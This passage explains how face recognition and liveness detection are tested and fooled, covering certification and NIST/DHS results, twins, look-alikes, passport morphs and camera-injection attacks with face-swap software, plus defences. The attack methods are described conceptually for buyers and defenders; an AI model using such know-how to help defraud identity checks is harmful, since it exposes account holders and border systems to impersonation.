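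The sample was also smaller than Sumsub's, with 125 attacks of five types: silicone masks, miniature 3D heads, live face swaps on a screen, live deepfakes and recorded deepfake videos on a phone. If each type had 25 attempts, zero successes for a type would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 11%, even if the software had responded every time. The two laboratories use the term "Level 3" for tests with different attacks and very different numbers of attempts.

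A full report can be more informative than either announcement. In a 2023 test of FaceTec's software, BixeLab made 150 attempts with each attack type and listed the error and non-response rates for each type.

### NIST's test of passive software

Government tests usually include products that do badly, whereas vendors have little reason to publicise a failure. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers. They used about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine presentations, nearly all of them still pictures. NIST kept the pictures secret so that developers could not train on them.

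The researchers compared the algorithms at two settings. One adjusted the threshold until the algorithm rejected 1% of genuine pictures and counted the attacks it missed. The other adjusted it until the algorithm missed 1% of attacks and counted the genuine pictures it rejected. These were the best results for attacks meant to impersonate someone:

| Attack type | Attack pictures | Attacks missed when 1% of genuine pictures are rejected | Genuine pictures rejected when 1% of attacks are missed |
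|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 0.03% |
| Photo on paper or tablet, edges visible | 1,417 | 0% | 0.01% |
| The same photos, edges out of view | 1,417 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% | 20.0% |

NIST named only the types that several developers could detect well, so outsiders can't tell what types 1 and 4 were. Each figure is the best result among 82 algorithms, and different algorithms led for different types. A buyer has to choose one product, which may do much worse on some types than the table shows.

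Several developers kept both error rates at 1% or below for silicone masks, which is surprisingly good for software that has only colour pictures. But the 207 pictures may show far fewer than 207 different masks, and the attack types were all publicly documented, so developers could have trained their software on similar attacks.

The algorithms did worse on the same 207 pictures when the task was to detect evasion, where a person hides their own identity instead of imitating someone else's. The best algorithm missed 5% of the masks when it rejected 1% of genuine pictures. Only 27 of the 82 algorithms attempted this task, which may explain part of the difference. Ngan and colleagues suggest that developers had built the functions for detecting impersonation and evasion to look for different attacks.

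Every algorithm also made more errors on photos, and some made many more, when the edges of the paper or tablet and the attacker's hands were cropped out of view. This fits Liu and colleagues' concern about networks that rely on the edge of a screen.

For every type of impersonation, adding up the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms worked better than using the best single algorithm. Many algorithms did better with video than with a still picture, though the test included only ten videos of silicone masks. Developers submitted all the algorithms in early 2023, and newer versions may be more accurate.

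### The Homeland Security tests of 2024 and 2025

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested commercial products in 2024, using phones and about 660 volunteers. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that DHS chose six active and 15 passive systems that it considered broadly representative of the state of the art. The limit for both error rates was 3%.

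The six active systems were better at stopping attacks than at accepting genuine users. They rejected between 3.5% and 58.6% of genuine presentations, so none met the limit on such rejections. Nine of the 15 passive systems did. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack.

DHS sorted its attacks into Classes A, B and C, from simple to sophisticated. It tested each active system on an iPhone and an Android phone, for 12 combinations of system and phone. Ten met the 3% limit for Class A attacks, but only six did for Classes B and C. For the passive systems, 21 of the 45 combinations of system and attack class met the limit, and fewer met it as the attacks became more sophisticated.

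The attacks included printed photos, pictures and videos on screens, and paper masks, according to Biometric Update's *Facephi touts ‘exceptional results’ on RIVTD face liveness detection test*. The published rates cover whole classes of attack, so there is no separate figure for masks. Some products missed even simple attacks. One system accepted 88% of attacks with prints and screens, though the median was 2%, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*.

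DHS counted a non-response as an error for genuine users but not for attacks, so the 38 attacks that got no response from Vida's software would not raise its APCER.

The next round, in 2025, gave mixed results again. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of six active systems met the requirement for stopping attacks, but only one of 12 passive systems did. The passive system, from Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. One active system stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine users, over the round's 5% limit.

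These results look much worse than the zeros in the laboratory letters, partly because a vendor can prepare for a certification test and repeat it. At iBeta, a company may retry twice after failing a preliminary review and once after failing the test itself. When Yoti became the first to pass Level 3, several other companies were still trying, according to Biometric Update's *Level 3 PAD test from iBeta sets the bar for biometric liveness*.

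The liveness company Aware passed a Level 3 evaluation at BixeLab. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports that Aware's passive system also stopped every Class C attack in the DHS test. But only Paravision's passive system met the overall requirement for attacks, so Aware's must have let through attacks in the simpler classes. BixeLab may have tested a different product or version, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

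### Dim light and automatic capture

In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (2026), Howard, Plesh and colleagues tested how often ordinary changes in conditions lead passive detectors to reject genuine users. They ran pictures of 634 volunteers through nine commercial systems from different vendors. Each volunteer used an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22.

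In one condition, the volunteers took their pictures in office light with help from staff, who asked for another picture if the first was poor. In the second, staff also helped, but the light was very dim, at 0 to 20 lux against 600 to 650 in the office condition. In the third, an app guided the volunteers and took the picture automatically, in light about as bright as in the office condition. The vendors had set their systems to reject about 1% of genuine users, and the researchers counted how many stayed below 3% on all three phones:

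| Condition | Systems below 3% on every phone | Average BPCER | Median BPCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office light, staff help | 7 of 9 | 4% | 0% |
| Automatic capture | 4 of 9 | 8% | 2% |
| Dim light, staff help | 1 of 9 | 14% | 4% |

The averages are higher than the medians because a few systems did very badly. One rejected almost nobody in office light or with automatic capture, but in dim light it rejected 66% of users on the iPhone, 38% on the Pixel and 4% on the Samsung. Another rejected up to 44% even in office light. The best system rejected no more than 2% on any phone in any condition.

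The researchers also fitted a statistical model to estimate how lighting and capture method affect a typical system. The model uses odds, the number of rejections divided by the number of acceptances. In office light, a typical system had a BPCER of 1.4%, so the odds were 0.014 / 0.986 = 0.0142. Dim light multiplied these odds by about four, to 0.058, or a BPCER of 5.4%. Automatic capture doubled the office-light odds, for a BPCER of 2.8%. In the model, the choice of phone mattered almost as much as the choice of vendor.

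Howard and colleagues did not test any attacks, so a low rejection rate in their study doesn't show that a system is secure. A detector that accepted everyone would have ranked first. The results still matter for security, because a company whose detector rejects many customers may loosen its threshold, and the detector will then miss more attacks in good light as well as in bad.

### Differences between groups of people

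The clearest difference measured so far is by age. In the 2024 DHS test, active systems rejected 9% of users aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those 46 and older. The difference was statistically significant in 10 of the 12 combinations of system and phone. Older people may have had more trouble following the on-screen instructions, but the test did not establish the cause.

The active systems showed no consistent differences by gender, race or skin tone. Biometric Update reports that one or two of the 15 passive systems showed a significant difference for each demographic grouping. Ngan and colleagues checked for differences by race and sex. They set each algorithm to reject about 3% of white men, then compared the rejection rates for other groups. The results varied between algorithms, with no obvious trend against any group.

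A buyer still needs figures for the specific product, because one detector may reject too many people in a group even if most detectors do not. The good results may also depend on good lighting, since the 2024 DHS test of passive systems used only well-lit pictures taken under staff supervision. Darker skin reflects less light, so dim rooms could plausibly affect people with dark skin more. Howard and colleagues measured their volunteers' skin tone with an instrument but published error rates only for all volunteers combined, so their results can't be used to check this.

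Fewer results show how well systems detect attacks by demographic group. Idemia, whose active system performed best in the 2024 test, says the system caught every attack in each gender, race and skin tone group.

Certification tests are usually too small to detect such differences. BixeLab's 2023 test had 15 genuine users, so three skin-tone groups of equal size would have had five people each. FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2024), the rules of an industry body that certifies login technology, covers the age, gender and skin tone of the people in a test. A mixed group of participants is useful, but comparing error rates between groups requires many people in each.

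### What a buyer can infer from a certificate

A Level 3 pass with no successful attacks is good evidence that skilled testers could not easily fool that version of the product with the masks and other copies they used. A product as easy to fool as the phones and tablets that Chen and colleagues attacked would have almost no chance of stopping all 150 attempts.

In Biometric Update's *iBeta expands biometric PAD compliance letter listing to help buyers*, iBeta stresses that the evidence applies only to the exact version tested, not to updates. This is a significant limitation for software that changes every few weeks. Sumsub's test used active detection in the phones' web browsers. A bank can't assume the same result if it builds the product into its own app, uses a passive version, or has customers with other phone models.

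A certificate also covers only attacks at the camera, because the standard excludes the security of the system as a whole (ISO, 2023). Injection attacks therefore need a separate test. If the laboratory tested only the liveness detector, the certificate doesn't show how readily the recogniser would match a mask to its target.

Buyers should therefore ask for the full report, which should give the attack types, the number of different masks, the non-responses and the BPCER. They can measure the BPCER again with their own customers, phones and lighting, which is much cheaper than commissioning masks.

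## Does a live, matching face prove who the person is?

Even a perfect liveness detector would show only that a living face was in front of the camera. A match adds that this face looks like the one in the enrolment record, but the operator usually wants to know whether this is the person who enrolled and what that person's name is.

### Being alike and being the same person

Philosophers distinguish two meanings of "the same". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* explains, things are qualitatively identical to the extent that they share properties, so two poodles are more alike than a poodle and a Great Dane. Numerical identity is the relation each thing has only to itself. The textbook chapter *What Makes You You* notes that identical twins may be "exactly the same" qualitatively but are two people, while Marilyn Monroe and Norma Jean Baker are one person with two names.

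A match score measures likeness, which isn't transitive as numerical identity is. If A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A must be the same person as C. But suppose a system accepts embeddings within 60 degrees of each other, and three embeddings in the same plane lie at 0, 50 and 100 degrees. The first matches the second and the second matches the third, yet the first and third don't match because they are 100 degrees apart.

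The encyclopedia also describes a language in which people with the same income are indistinguishable. They are still different people, but the language has no words for their differences. An embedding describes a face in far more detail, but it is also a limited description, computed from one small picture.

A match can still be good evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* separates what makes someone the same person over time from how we find out. Many philosophers think the first depends on psychological continuity, such as memories carried over from the past, while others think it depends on having the same body or being the same organism. A court may rightly conclude from matching fingerprints that the accused is the criminal, but having those fingerprints is not what makes him the criminal, since he could lose his fingers and someone else could have the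 same prints. Likewise, a person with severe burns may no longer match their face template, and someone else may match it.

The strength of the evidence depends on who else might be in front of the camera. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

$$\frac{P(\text{owner}\mid\text{match})}{P(\text{other}\mid\text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{owner})}{P(\text{other})}\times\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{owner})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{other})}$$

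The left side is the odds, after a match, that the person is the owner of the template rather than a particular kind of impostor. The first fraction on the right is the odds before the check. The second is the probability that the owner would match divided by the probability that the impostor would. With an FNMR of 0.2% and an FMR of 1 in 10,000, that fraction is 0.998 / 0.0001 = 9,980 for a random stranger. If the odds were even before the check, they are 9,980 to 1 afterwards. For other kinds of impostor, the fraction can be much smaller.

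### Where the name comes from

An embedding contains no name. On a phone, the template belongs to whoever enrolled, and the phone can work without a record of who that is. A bank typically compares a new customer's face with the photo on an identity document and enrolls the face under the name on that document. Later matches link the customer's face to the enrolled face, which the bank's record links to a name.

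Errors in the record don't show up in the match score. Suppose Ben opens an account in Carl's name, using a forged document with Ben's photo. If the bank doesn't notice the forgery, Ben will match the account's photo with excellent scores for years, and the real Carl will be rejected. A more accurate recogniser would accept Ben and reject Carl more consistently.

### Identical twins in NIST's test

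Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, tested how often recognisers accept one twin as the other. They used 5,938 pictures of 698 pairs of twins. Some were high-quality portraits taken at the Twins Days festivals in Ohio between 2010 and 2018, and others were lower-quality pictures from US travel and immigration records. The researchers set each algorithm's threshold so that it accepted 1 in 10,000 pairs of unrelated people of the same sex. These are the false match rates for five algorithms that were among the most accurate on mugshots:

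| Algorithm | Identical twins | Fraternal twins, same sex | Fraternal twins, different sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenseTime, December 2021 | 99.6% | 81.2% | 2.9% |
| SenseTime, May 2021 | 99.6% | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Paravision | 99.5% | 78.3% | 4.4% |
| PSL | 99.5% | 84.8% | 16.2% |
| Idemia | 99.6% | 78.3% | 5.9% |

For an identical twin, the second fraction in Bayes' rule is about 0.998 / 0.996, or almost exactly 1. If either twin could have been holding the phone, a match barely changes the odds of which one it was. A liveness check doesn't help, because either one would pass it.

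A few algorithms accepted fewer identical twins, but they also often failed to match two pictures of the same twin. Algorithms that did better on mugshots were no better at separating twins of the same sex. Older twins' similarity scores were somewhat lower but still above the threshold.

The festival pictures may make the problem look slightly worse than it is, because twins there often coordinate their hair, make-up and clothes. But the algorithms couldn't separate the twins in the immigration pictures either, and those came from ordinary travel. That set has only 152 pairs, though, and doesn't record which twins were identical.

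### A network that told twins apart

NIST's result seems to conflict with another experiment from the same year. In *Twin identification over viewpoint change*, Parde, Strehle and colleagues (2022) showed 87 students 120 pairs of face pictures, cropped to leave out most of the hair. Forty pairs showed the same person, 40 showed identical twins, and 40 showed strangers of the same sex and race and similar age. The students rated on a five-point scale how sure they were that each pair showed the same person. The researchers ran the same pairs through a network much like the one in Hill and colleagues' caricature study.

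They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen pair of pictures of one person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen pair showing two people, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The students averaged these results:

| Second picture | AUC, strangers | AUC, identical twins |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 0.969 | 0.874 |
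| Turned 45 degrees | 0.933 | 0.691 |
| Turned 90 degrees | 0.869 | 0.652 |

The network scored 1.0 with strangers and 0.96 with twins, and it did at least as well as every student in all but one condition.

The two studies are compatible because AUC measures only the order of the scores, while NIST measured how many were above a fixed threshold. Suppose pairs of pictures of one person score 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, pairs of twins score 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65, and the threshold is 0.5. Every same-person pair scores higher than every twin pair, so the AUC is a perfect 1, but the system accepts every twin pair as a match.

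A threshold of 0.78 would separate these six pairs. But genuine users with an old enrolment photo or in bad light might score only 0.6. Hanaoka and colleagues conclude that a threshold high enough to reject twins would also reject so many genuine users that the system would be useless. The network's scores contain information about which twin is which, but a border gate that compares everyone at one threshold can't use it.

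### Skin marks

*Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins* (Zang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent networks on 80 pairs of celebrity twins, using 12 pictures of each person from the web. Half of the 21,120 comparisons were between two pictures of the same person, and half were between pictures of two twins. The networks were right in just over 76% of the comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The pictures probably varied more than in Parde and colleagues' test, which may explain part of the difference from the AUC of 0.96.

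In 43 of the 80 pairs, a mole, freckle or other mark could distinguish the twins. Zang and colleagues found that the networks did not use these marks. A small mole can almost disappear in a crop of 112 by 112 pixels. Training also does little to make a network sensitive to moles, since almost everyone in a training set can be distinguished without them.

People do use marks such as moles, scars and freckles to compare faces. In an earlier experiment that Zang and colleagues review, Biswas and colleagues gave 25 people unlimited time to compare 100 pairs of pictures. The participants were right 93% of the time on average, and the best made no mistakes. They relied on these marks for over 40% of their correct answers but only 15% of their wrong ones. With two seconds per pair, average accuracy fell to about 79%.

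Developers can also design software to look for skin marks. One program that Zang and colleagues describe compared the marks' type and position and was 96% accurate on twins. However, its developers had chosen the best picture of each person from a high-resolution collection. *AHAN* (2026), which proposes a network for this task, concludes that no method yet works in all conditions.

Identical twins account for only three or four in every 1,000 births, so a bank might accept this weakness. The risk is greater for each twin, because the person most likely to pass as them is their sibling, who may also know their birthday and have access to their phone.

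### Unrelated look-alikes

An impostor can be unrelated to the person they impersonate. Parde and colleagues describe a study in which two people counted as potential look-alikes if a network scored them as at least as similar as the average pair of identical twins. Among 15,455 people who were not known to be twins, 6,153 (39.8%) had at least one potential look-alike. With a stricter limit, only 288 did.

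In a later study, which Zang and colleagues cite, Sami and colleagues concluded that pairs of look-alikes are "quite rare". Both findings can be true. Two strangers are very unlikely to look alike, but a large collection contains so many pairs that many people have a double in it. The 15,455 people form about 119 million pairs. If each of the 6,153 people with a look-alike had exactly one, only about 3,100 of those pairs, or one in 39,000, would be look-alikes. Some of the apparent doubles may also be one celebrity under two labels, the kind of database error that Grother lists.

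The false match rate (FMR) matters when an attacker can choose the impostor. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, a gang that compares a victim's photo with pictures of 20,000 possible accomplices can expect about two matches. Either accomplice would be a living person without a mask, so a liveness check would have nothing to detect. At an FMR of one in a million, the expected number of matches falls to 0.02. A strict threshold therefore helps protect against unrelated look-alikes, though it does little against twins.

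A person checking the result might reject some of these impostors, because people and networks don't always agree on who looks alike. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared 177 people with 10 networks. People and networks tended to agree on how similar two pictures of one person looked, with an average correlation of 0.27, but often disagreed on pictures of different people. The journal version of Parde and colleagues' study, *Twin Identification over Viewpoint Change*, found more agreement. For pairs of strangers, the network's scores and the students' average ratings had correlations of 0.43 to 0.47. Higher correlations are expected with average ratings, because averaging removes much of the variation between individuals, and even these correlations allow plenty of disagreement.

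### Passport photos that match two people

A face morph is a single picture blended from photographs of two people so that a recogniser will match it to either of them. In a typical attack, an accomplice with a clean record applies for a passport using a morph of themselves and a criminal. The picture looks enough like the applicant that the official issues a genuine passport, which the criminal then uses to travel. At the border gate, the passport is valid and the criminal's live face matches the photo, but the name is the accomplice's.

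A simple model shows why one picture can match two people. Let $A$ and $B$ be the embeddings of the two original photographs, each of length 1, and let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between them. If the morph's embedding $M$ lies exactly halfway between the two directions, its match score with either photograph is

$$A\cdot M = B\cdot M = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}.$$

For two people whose embeddings are at right angles, $c = 0$ and the score is 0.71. With a threshold of 0.5, the morph matches both of them, although they don't match each other. The attack is easier if the accomplice already looks somewhat like the criminal. With $c = 0.36$, the score rises to 0.82. Real scores would be lower, because the gate takes a new picture, and a blended picture doesn't necessarily produce an embedding exactly halfway between the two people's embeddings.

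The earliest morphing programs lined up the landmarks of two faces and blended the pictures. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues still consider this a strong attack that takes few resources, though newer image generators leave fewer visible flaws. One such generator, MIPGAN, is trained to keep both people recognisable. Detectors tuned to one morphing method do poorly on others, just as liveness detectors do poorly on unfamiliar attacks.

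The passport office can avoid most of this by taking the photograph itself, so that the applicant can't supply a blended one. A border gate has fewer options, but it can compare the passport photo with a trusted picture taken on the spot, which may reveal traces of the second face.

### Do people have the same problem?

One objection is that people also recognise each other by appearance. A guard who lets in an employee because he knows her face has no more direct access to her identity than a camera does, and her twin could deceive him too.

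The objection is right about looking. The students in Parde and colleagues' experiment made more mistakes than the network, even with strangers. Copies can deceive people too, as the wax figures and the mask of the French defence minister did. Even knowing a face extremely well doesn't always help. Zang and colleagues review an experiment in which identical twins saw cropped faces for 30 milliseconds and were no better at recognising their own face than their sibling's, though they probably had no time to look for a mole.

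Familiarity does help when there is more time. *Twin Identification over Viewpoint Change* notes that people match faces far more accurately when they know the person. In another experiment that Zang and colleagues review, 19 people practised naming a pair of twins until they were right 90% of the time. They then rated pictures of the same twin as more alike, and pictures of the two twins as less alike, than they had before. A friend has had years of practice and may have learned the details that tell the twins apart.

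The usual reply to the objection is that people can draw on much more than a face. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists memory and physical continuity among the kinds of evidence for who someone is. A colleague may have watched you walk in from your car, and she may know that you have a twin. She can also ask what you and she discussed at lunch yesterday, which a twin or a mask wearer would find hard to answer.

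This reply is convincing when friends or colleagues are judging who someone is, but not when a border guard sees a traveller for thirty seconds. The guard has only a face, a document and a few answers that an impostor could have rehearsed. Context can also help the impostor, as it probably did in the minister fraud.

Software can use context too. A bank can check whether the login comes from the customer's usual phone and whether the payment resembles earlier ones. Both people and machines can mistake a likeness for the person. A close friend is hard to deceive because they have a lot of evidence from different sources, while a face recogniser on its own has only the face.

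### Injection attacks

Every liveness check described so far assumes that the pictures come from the camera. A banking app normally gets video from the phone or computer as a stream of frames. An attacker who controls the device can install a virtual camera, a program that appears to the app as a camera but supplies any video the attacker wants. The attacker can also modify the function that the app calls to get its frames. In both cases, the app receives ordinary image data that never passed through the lens.

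Real-time face-swap software makes injection much more effective. The attacker sits in front of a real camera, and the software replaces their face in every frame before passing the video on. If the app prompts them to turn their head, the false face turns with it. An unpredictable prompt stops a recorded video but not this attack, because a living person is responding.

In late July 2026, Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, tried this on selfie video, a feature Google had introduced on 23 July to let people get back into their accounts. During setup, the user follows prompts to move their head, and Google stores the video to compare with a later one. Google says the feature has several layers of protection against fake photos, videos and deepfakes.

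Khambholia (2026), in *Red-teaming Google's new selfie video sign-in proves liveness is not enough*, describes a test in which an employee followed Google's instructions on a Windows 11 laptop while commercially available face-swap software replaced the employee's face with another person's. The team made two complete enrolment attempts, and Google's system accepted both.

Two successes show that the attack can work, but not how often. If each attempt had a 22% chance of success, two attempts would both succeed about 5% of the time, so the true rate could be far below 100%. The test used one type of computer and browser. The company withheld its exact method and the names of its tools, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test. The company also has a commercial interest in the result.

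The team enrolled a new face on its own Google account, so there was no earlier face to match. It did not try to recover an account by imitating its owner, which would also require the false face to match the stored video. The test therefore doesn't show that anyone can take over a Google account. Khambholia acknowledges this and says that such an attack would need separate testing. The clearest risk from the result is that a false face can become the reference for later comparisons.

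The blogger onyxdigital points out in *The backlash to Google's selfie sign-in is aimed at the wrong thing* that Google's announcement doesn't mention injection attacks or any check that the video comes from a genuine camera. Google may still have such protection, since companies often keep these measures secret.

Human reviewers may not be a reliable backup. At the hacker convention DEF CON 34, Reality Defender invited hundreds of security professionals to tell real voices, faces and videos from synthetic ones. Khambholia reports that their average score was below 50%, although they knew that half of the examples were fake. This is weak evidence of how trained staff would do, because it was a game run by a company that sells automated detection, and its examples may have been unusually difficult.

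### Defences against injection

Some defences look for signs of tampering on the device, such as a known virtual camera or a modified app. Others examine the video for traces of face-swapping but, like other detectors, may miss new methods. A third approach is attestation, in which secure hardware signs data with a secret key to show where it came from. If a camera signed its frames, a bank could reject any video that came from elsewhere or that software had altered.

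Attestation protects the route from the camera to the bank, but a camera pointed at a mask or a screen would still produce correctly signed pictures of it. A remote service therefore also needs liveness detection, which examines what was in front of the camera.

Standards now treat presentation attacks and injection attacks separately. CEN/TS 18099, a 2024 European technical specification, covers how to test defences against injected biometric data, which the ISO/IEC standard for presentation attacks leaves out. NIST's current digital identity guidelines, published in 2025, also call for protection against injected and forged media when a service checks identities remotely.

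NIST's guidelines also limit how much a service may rely on a face. *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation software, reports that the guidelines require an FMR of 0.01% or lower and recommend an FNMR below 5%. At an FMR of 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, the algorithms in NIST's test accepted nearly all identical twins. For logging in, the guidelines allow a biometric only in combination with a physical authenticator, such as a phone or security key that holds a secret.

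### Adding a device or a document

A login that combines a face with a device key usually works like this:

1. At enrolment, the phone creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key in a secure chip and sends the public key to the bank.
2. When the customer logs in, the bank sends the phone a new random number.
3. The phone compares the customer's face with the template. If they match, the chip signs the number with the private key.
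4. The bank checks the signature with the public key.

The bank never receives a video, so an attacker can't replace one on its way there. A look-alike in another country fails because they don't have the phone. If a particular impostor has a 99.5% chance of matching but only a 1% chance of getting the phone, and the two are independent, the chance of doing both is about 1%. A twin who lives in the same house could have a much higher chance of getting the phone, and requiring it would then add little protection.

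When a customer loses their phone, the bank needs another way to let them back in, and an attacker can claim to have lost the phone too. If recovery requires only a selfie video, the account is only as secure as that video check. A weakness in a recovery feature such as Google's could therefore matter even for people who normally log in with a key.

A passport can link a face to a name. Its chip contains a photograph with the issuing country's digital signature, so a gate can confirm that nobody has changed the picture since the passport was issued. The signature doesn't show that the original photograph was right. If the passport office accepted a morph, the morph will be correctly signed. A twin who borrows the passport will also match the signed photograph.

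Face recognition has great difficulty with identical twins, but their fingerprints and irises differ, so scanning those would distinguish most twins. The FBI has collected faces, fingerprints and irises from siblings at the Twins Days festival for over 15 years, according to Identity Week's *FBI evaluates next-gen AI biometrics through long-term twins research*. The article describes automated matching as an aid to forensic examiners, who also need other evidence. Another biometric would not correct a false name. If Ben enrols his fingerprints as Carl, they too will match "Carl".

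### When every check is correct

A system can identify the right person and still produce the wrong result. For example, a robber may force someone to look at their own phone and approve a payment. The face is live and belongs to the account holder, and the phone contains the right key. Apple's attention check makes it harder to use a sleeping person's face, but a frightened person can easily pass it.

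Better recognition can't solve this problem, because the bank has correctly identified the person but still doesn't know whether they agree to the payment. A limit or a delay on large transfers may help by giving the victim time to call the bank after the robber has gone.
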